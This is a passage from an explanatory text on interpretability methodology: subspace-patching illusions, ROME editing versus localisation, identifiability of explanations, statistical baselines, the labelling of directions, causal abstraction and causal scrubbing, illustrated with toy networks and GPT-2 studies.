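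Their main technical argument is that the test fails on the toy network, where everyone agrees that s carries the signal. The direction of s also has an ignored part, and removing that part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector from x = 2 into x = 0 gives an output of 0.4, only 20% of the full effect, so the test would classify the correct direction as an illusion.

This calculation assumes that the shortened vector isn't rescaled. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, removes the loss and makes the output 2, whereas Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. The diagonal direction also keeps its full effect when rescaled. Without rescaling it keeps 40%, which is more than the correct direction keeps. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right to distrust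 it here, though not for the reason they give.

The test is more informative in GPT-2, because the MLP affects later layers through 768 dimensions rather than one, and rescaling doesn't automatically restore the effect. The −8% from patching the whole layer is further evidence, and it doesn't depend on how the direction is split.

A deeper disagreement is about the choice of coordinates. Let p = (d + m)/√2 and q = (d − m)/√2. The toy network's output is then √2·p − √2·q + s, and on an input x the three terms are x, −x and x. In these coordinates, the diagonal direction p carries a copy of the input and q cancels it. Wu and colleagues consider this a valid second description of the same network. Makelov and colleagues agree for the toy example. In a transformer, though, the change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream, and they find it implausible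 that every MLP layer between two communicating parts contains a perfectly cancelling pair.

Wu and colleagues also think the effect in GPT-2 is too weak to matter. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and they call this a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can halve without visible change, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a partial effect is still large for one component, since three such components could together reverse the answer.

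Both sides are partly right. A careful researcher would not conclude from a 4.2% success rate that the MLP direction carries the name order on its own. But circuits often consist of several partial contributions, and a researcher who counted this direction among them would be adding a route that the model probably doesn't use.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

The same question comes up when researchers edit a model's knowledge. Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find the MLP layers that seem to store a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Their editing method, ROME, then changes the model's answer by adding a matrix, the product of one column and one row, to the output weights of one such layer. The edit's success seemed to confirm that the fact had been stored there.

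Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal localisation did not predict where editing a fact succeeds. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes, edits also work in layers where causal tracing indicates that the fact is not stored.

For example, in the toy network, changing the weight of d from 0 to −1 makes the output −x + x = 0 for every input. The edit completely controls the output through d, a number that the original network ignored. Such an edit only needs a number that carries information about the input, because the edit itself supplies the connection to the output.

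Makelov and colleagues give evidence that ROME can work in this way. For edits in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, they looked for a change along a single direction of the MLP's activations that would have nearly the same effect as the edit. After they removed the part of the direction that the original weights ignore, every change raised the probability of the new answer by less than 0.001. The changes had therefore depended almost entirely on activity that normally has no effect.

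Cohen and colleagues (2023) and Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that editing one fact in a model often fails to change other facts that follow from it. For example, an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also change the model's directions to the tower so that they lead to Rome. These findings are evidence against treating a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

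Finding where information normally flows is a different task from finding where a change will have the desired effect. This distinction matters for the workflow in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which treats localising as a diagnosis and steering as the intervention that follows it. Someone who only wants to edit a model needs to compare the possible locations by trying the edits. Explaining the model requires other evidence, because the normal route can't be inferred from the best place to edit.

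### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even when an intervention uses only the normal route, its result may fit more than one explanation. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has two ReLU units, u = ReLU(a + b) and v = ReLU(a + b − 1), and its output is u − 2v.

| Inputs equal to 1 | u | v | u − v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
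| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher concludes that the network counts the ones, using u, and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1. Another concludes that u − v represents "at least one", v represents "both", and the network subtracts v from u − v without ever counting the ones.

We can test these accounts by swapping values between inputs. For example, we can run the network on an input with a single 1 and replace one value with the value it takes on the input (1, 1). If we replace the count and keep v fixed, the output should be 2 − 0 = 2 under the first account, and it is. If we replace "at least one" and keep v fixed, the output should be 1 − 0 = 1 under the second, and it is. Both accounts will pass every such test, because u − 2v and (u − v) − v are the same expression. Other evidence could still favour one of them. For example, if another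 part of the network used u without v, counting would be the more natural description.

An explanation is identifiable if the tests leave only one candidate. Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list every candidate. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit allowed different interpretations, and different algorithms matched the same network under causal tests. This ambiguity doesn't matter to a user who needs only predictions, since either account of the network above predicts its output perfectly. But a claim that the network "really" counts would need more support.

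A measured effect can also arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a careless analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. The paper argues that interpretability needs statistical baselines, so that researchers compare an explanation with explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. One baseline is to repeat the whole search on a network with random weights. If a search over directions reaches a 46.7% effect in most random networks, the same effect in the trained network is no evidence that training created the direction. Makelov and colleagues' experiment with random MLP weights is a small version of this check.

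This kind of baseline can rule out an explanation that is no better than chance, but it can't distinguish between the two accounts of the small network, because both would beat it.

### From "this direction matters" to "this direction means X"

Researchers usually want a name for what they have found, such as "the France direction", and the name makes a much larger claim than the measurement. Suppose that ablating some direction makes a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". At least three labels fit, and each predicts something different on other prompts:

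| Prompt | "France" | "Capital cities" | The word "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Italy is … | No effect | Less "Rome" | No effect |
| Most people in France speak … | Less "French" | No effect | No effect |
| The Trojan prince who took Helen was … | No effect | No effect | Less "Paris" |

A researcher who tests only the original prompt has no reason to prefer any of the three.

The risk of accepting a wrong label is greatest when people choose the label after seeing the data. If they test 100 directions against 20 possible labels each and accept matches at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about 100 matches even if every label is wrong. Most of these matches will look sensible because people put sensible labels on the list.

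Correlation alone can suggest a convincing but wrong label for a component. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, much as neurons in the visual system do. None of the five examples they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording think the pattern probably reflects different stages of the game.

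The same happens in language models. Huang and colleagues (2023, cited by Wu and colleagues) studied neuron descriptions that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL. They found that some neurons correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on predictions in tasks that used the concept. Naming a neuron after the texts that activate it most adds to the problem, because it can give conflicting names on different datasets (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021).

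Researchers can also choose a label that goes beyond what their experiments tested. Mirror neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Some researchers inferred that these neurons let the monkey understand the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no independent test of whether the monkey understood anything. A direction labelled "deception" in a language model also needs an independent test. If the experiment's prompts only contrast true statements with false ones, the direction may represent falsehood, or just how unusual a sentence is.

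Some effects don't generalise at all. In one experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris". Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce the answer it was trained on, so it would match an algorithm that always returns that answer. Such an algorithm explains nothing about how the model recalls facts. They recommend training each direction on many examples and testing it on others.

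### What makes an explanation stronger

Predicting a specific new output, as in the Jacobian-lens swap of the spider for the ant, gives stronger evidence than predicting that an intervention will damage the model's performance. But the diagonal patch in the toy network also produced a specific predicted output, so this kind of success shows only that a researcher can control the model through a direction, not that the model uses that direction.

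Causal abstraction makes such predictions systematic, as in the earlier test for the carry in 17 + 25. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. For the name task, the algorithm might first determine whether the repeated name comes first or second, and then choose the other name. If a sentence begins with "Mary and John" and repeats "John", the repeated name comes second, so the algorithm chooses "Mary". If we change the variable to "first", the algorithm chooses the second name, "John", and the network should do the same after the corresponding patch.

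Wu and colleagues repeated this test and got the predicted answer in about 70% of cases for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and in 4% for the MLP. In another study, of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, they report about 85% even on inputs unlike those used for training. A score of 100% would mean that the algorithm describes the network faithfully under the interventions they performed, but a different algorithm could do so too, as the counting example shows.

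In causal scrubbing (Chan et al., 2022), the researcher changes everything that is unimportant according to the explanation, rather than what is important, and checks that the behaviour survives. Suppose the explanation is that a head's output depends only on the order of the names. The researcher would replace that output with the same head's output on another prompt that has the same order but different names, places and objects, whereas ordinary resampling would draw from any prompt. If performance falls, the head's output contained relevant information that the explanation left out.

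Scrubbing detects the misleading explanation of the toy network, but the swap test does not. If the diagonal of d and m carried the whole signal, we could take s from any input without changing the output. But when we run the network on x = 0 and take s from x = 2, the output is 2 instead of 0, so this explanation fails. The explanation that s carries the signal passes, because the output stays the same when we take d and m from any input.

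A very vague explanation can still pass. If someone claims only that a head depends on the entire prompt, the only permitted replacement is the original value, so scrubbing changes nothing. The test is more informative when the explanation allows more replacements. Researchers also usually judge scrubbing by average performance. As with faithfulness scores, averaging can hide errors in opposite directions on different prompts.

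Jonas and Kording mention an even stricter standard from biology and neuroscience, by which we understand a part when we can describe its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic part could replace it. In a neural network, this would mean writing code from the explanation, replacing the component with that code and running the model. Unlike an ablation, the replacement has to produce the right value on every input. An explanation made up of verbs like "mediates" is too vague to turn into code.

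New prompts are most useful when they distinguish between the candidate labels, as in the "Paris" example, rather than adding more sentences of the same type. Transfer to a different task is even stronger evidence. Arora and colleagues found that component scores learned on one task carried over to related ones, which they present as a sign that the scores generalise. This result supports the claim that the tasks share components, but not any particular account of what those components do.

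Agreement between two methods is more useful as evidence if they could have gone wrong in different ways. Makelov and colleagues used two methods to find a direction in the residual stream that encodes the order of the names. They trained one direction on the model's answers and computed the other from the gradient of the name movers' attention, without using the answers. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions, and patching along either one greatly reduced the model's preference for the right name. The heads that earlier work had identified as the source of the signal also wrote to the trained direction. Agreement between two gradient-based scores would be weaker evidence, because they can share the same error.

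Methods can also agree on which components matter but disagree about how the signal is distributed among them. Path patching had identified heads 6 and 10 of layer 8 as carrying the name order. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction on all of that layer's heads except one, the score fell most when the omitted head was 6 or 10. But a direction in any single head scored 0%, and one in heads 6 and 10 together scored below 20%. They conclude that the signal is spread across the heads, so the path patching result is a good guide to where to look but an incomplete description of how the layer represents the name order.
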